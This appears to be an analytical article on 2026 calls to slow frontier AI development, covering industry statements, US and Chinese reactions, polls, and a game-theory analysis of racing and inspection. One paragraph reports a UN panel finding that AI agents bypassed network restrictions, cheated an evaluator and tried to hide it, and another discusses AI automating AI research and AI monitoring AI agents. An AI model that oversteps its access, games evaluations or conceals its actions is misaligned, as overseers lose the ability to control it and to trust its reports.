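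Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. That estimate is not unusual among AI researchers, since 47% of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. Hubinger's estimate stands out because it covers only ten years, while the survey question had no time limit.

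In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies express fear in private but choose softer words for the press. If so, company staff should give higher risk estimates than other researchers in anonymous surveys. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% for both industry and other researchers, but the survey was conducted in 2023, and "industry" covered far more than the few companies Coxon meant.

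Amodei published an essay on 12 September arguing that the industry should slow down. TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a news feature with the same title as the July statement, quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to work on alignment. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day.

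Anthropic promised to carry out the first part of the essay's three-part plan whatever its rivals did. It would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems so that they could check its safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training. Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). By comparison, outside testers had two to three weeks of access to GPT-5 in 2025.

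Admitting permanent evaluators does not slow either company down, because a developer could admit them and still start its largest training run. But the evaluators could tell outsiders whether a company was keeping a later promise to slow down, so they are an early version of the tools that employees requested in July.

On 28 September, 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper on what could happen if AI takes over AI research, and urged governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). Jeong (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that AI wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, up from less than 10% in January 2025, and that the researchers thought AI could, within two years, take over most complex research projects that now take people months.

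They proposed specific measures:

- Companies would report how much of their AI research they have automated.
- Regulators would station inspectors inside the companies.
- There would be a mechanism to scale back or pause development if a company did not meet safety standards.
- Governments would prepare for a shock to the labour market and for conflict between states.

This comes much closer to a policy than the July statement does. The third measure would allow a forced slowdown, but only after a company failed to meet a standard.

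Company leaders who call for restraint also have reasons to avoid it. Martin notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. But Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to the warnings by pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory third-party audits. Those efforts are seriously inconsistent with calling for a slowdown, because nobody can verify one without some form of outside inspection. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards governments had not yet required, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

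### Washington's answer

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered the first warnings on the day Coxon resigned: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. After Amodei's essay, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI, wins". According to TechRadar, Trump also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI and dismissed the fears, saying they were about things that won't happen.

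Bessent's stated objection is about China, and he leaves open whether AI is dangerous. Trump shares that objection but also rejects the danger, so a perfect inspection system would remove Bessent's objection but only one of Trump's.

The administration suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and it also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, Nolan reports. The voluntary tests in the June executive order also take place before release. But a company can still use a finished model in its own research before releasing it. If the main danger is that AI speeds up the building of more powerful AI, keeping a model from customers does little to reduce it.

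### Beijing's answer

TechRadar reports that Beijing described the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation "will only disrupt the process of global AI governance".

In the essay Guo was replying to, Amodei did more than make a proposal about pace. He also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, which no Chinese spokesperson was likely to endorse. In the quoted remarks, Guo neither offered nor refused to slow down, so they are weak evidence for Bessent's prediction that China won't pause, although they don't contradict it.

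Earlier Chinese statements mostly concern who gets to take part in AI. In June another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI does not belong only to major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In July President Xi Jinping called for a global effort on AI governance and objected to the "overstretching" of national security concerns, according to Ng and Chan's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). His objection is to American limits on sharing technology. If China made easing those limits a condition of any agreement, Washington would have to give up one of its ways of staying ahead.

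*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects more encouraging Chinese statements, including one about making sure that people have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence and was looking for hopeful signs. The collection shows that stopping AI in an emergency is part of Chinese discussion, but accepting foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres would be a much larger step.

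Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have proposed a mutual slowdown to the other. Until one does, American officials can keep saying that China would refuse, and Chinese officials can keep describing the subject as an American attempt to hold China back.

### What researchers and the public think of the pace

More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% supported slower progress, but differences in the wording or the people asked could explain the gap.

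Two polls in the autumn of 2026 asked Americans about AI. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast", so President Trump's refusal to slow AI development divides Republicans. Two thirds of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI.

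In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). That is nearly the reverse of the administration's order of priorities. But people rated each aim separately, without having to choose between them, so someone who thinks both are very important might still oppose a slowdown that let China catch up.

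A person can also think that AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, feared losing work to self-driving trucks. Retraining or wage insurance might ease that fear as much as a slower pace would. The second poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, asked about this more directly and found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

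Public opinion on the pace of AI development therefore seems closer to Amodei's position than to Trump's. But both polls came soon after weeks of alarming news, and the view that development is too fast may fade if nothing terrible happens.

### Experts who would start elsewhere

Experts can oppose making a slowdown the priority without thinking AI is harmless. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative and want more evidence on whether it will start to improve itself. They argue that the speed of AI's effects on society will depend less on models' capabilities than on people and organisations, which change slowly. In their view, institutions provide stability but need serious reform, and making models safe is one defence among many. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand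 attacks and failures and recover from them.

Medicine is one of their examples. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. According to Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, they conclude that the trials should be redesigned, and they criticise people who treat institutions as fixed and try to slow the technology instead.

Their approach has the large practical advantage of not requiring governments to trust each other or inspectors to visit data centres. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records is better protected against an AI-driven attack whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or one that anybody can download.

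The argument from bottlenecks works less well where harm does not have to pass through slow institutions. A drug company needs approval before it can sell an AI-designed medicine, but an AI agent can break into another company's servers without anyone's approval. According to *Who Can Say No?*, a United Nations scientific panel found that OpenAI's agents had bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, all between May and July 2026. The bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits would not have delayed these actions.

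A slowdown would also give more time to build resilience, and Altman gave this reason for pacing development. Bengio sat on the expert council whose strategy for Europe, published on 14 September, made resilience to AI crises one of five urgent objectives. Two weeks later, he put his name to the paper that proposed a way to pause development. Building resilience and slowing development compete for political attention and money, but a government could pursue both.

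Slowing down has downsides too. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected over a million more deaths from three infectious diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow than if it is rapid. A delay of one or two years is much smaller than the difference between those scenarios, so it would presumably lead to fewer additional deaths, but not zero. Slowing down would also have an economic cost. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI will reach as much as 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a sharp cut could hurt far more than a few technology companies.

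Others think a slowdown is desirable but doubt that anyone could achieve it. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that promises by single companies or countries would be hard to keep until the United States, China and the main laboratories joined the same talks. Martin sees fatalism in the industry, where people assume that somebody will eventually build whatever can be built. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical, and the most anyone can hope for is enough delay to put protections in place.

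### Disagreeing about the danger or about the deal

The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already said at Davos in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Their doubt was about how others would behave, whereas someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would oppose a slowdown even if every rival promised to join. News reports often treat both as opponents of a slowdown, but different evidence would change each one's mind.

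Martin and Axios both describe the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races because it fears that the other will. Whether it really is one depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose a developer gives each possible outcome a score, where higher is better:

| Outcome | Score if racing seems fairly safe | Score if racing seems very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers slow down | 10 | 10 |
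| Only the rival slows down | 12 | 7 |
| Both race | 6 | 3 |
| Only this developer slows down | 0 | 0 |

A developer who thinks racing is fairly safe does better by racing whatever the rival does. It gets 12 points instead of 10 if the rival slows down, and 6 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so proof that the rival had slowed down would not give the developer a reason to slow down too. Yet both developers would prefer slowing together (10 points each) to racing together (6 each), so they might accept an agreement that punished cheating by more than the two points it gains.

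A developer that thinks racing is very dangerous would rather slow down if its rival does (a payoff of 10 instead of 7) and race if its rival races (3 instead of 0). Its choice depends on *p*, the chance that the rival keeps its promise to slow down. Slowing down is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so slowing down is better when *p* is above 50%. Inspectors who raised *p* from 40% to 60% would change the developer's decision, even without penalties.

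The same reasoning applies to governments. Better inspection could persuade an administration to slow down if it privately fears losing control of AI but doubts China's word. Inspection alone won't persuade an administration that believes nothing matters more than staying ahead. Bessent's statement fits either view, which is one reason it is hard to tell what would change American policy.

Inspection would be difficult in any case. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear arms treaties. Inspectors can count missiles, and a large data centre is also hard to hide, but they would have to know whether its chips were serving customers, training a new model or running thousands of AI researchers. Jeong reports that Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta and one of the September paper's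 22 authors, told the Wall Street Journal that people already need AI to monitor the work of AI agents. Inspectors would need it too, and might have to rely on systems supplied by the companies they were inspecting.

Even if inspection works, countries would still have to agree on how to share the burden. A limit that held every developer to the same slow rate would preserve the leader's advantage, which the United States might like and China would probably reject. A limit on capability would let the others catch up before they had to stop, which would reverse the two countries' interests. The July statement calls only for tools, which avoids this choice and probably helped it attract signatures from rival companies.

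*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising remedies. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority at first, but also some unexpected common ground. The survey would be most useful if it also asked how likely respondents think a catastrophe is at the current pace of development, and whether they would support a slowdown if inspectors could confirm that every major developer had joined.
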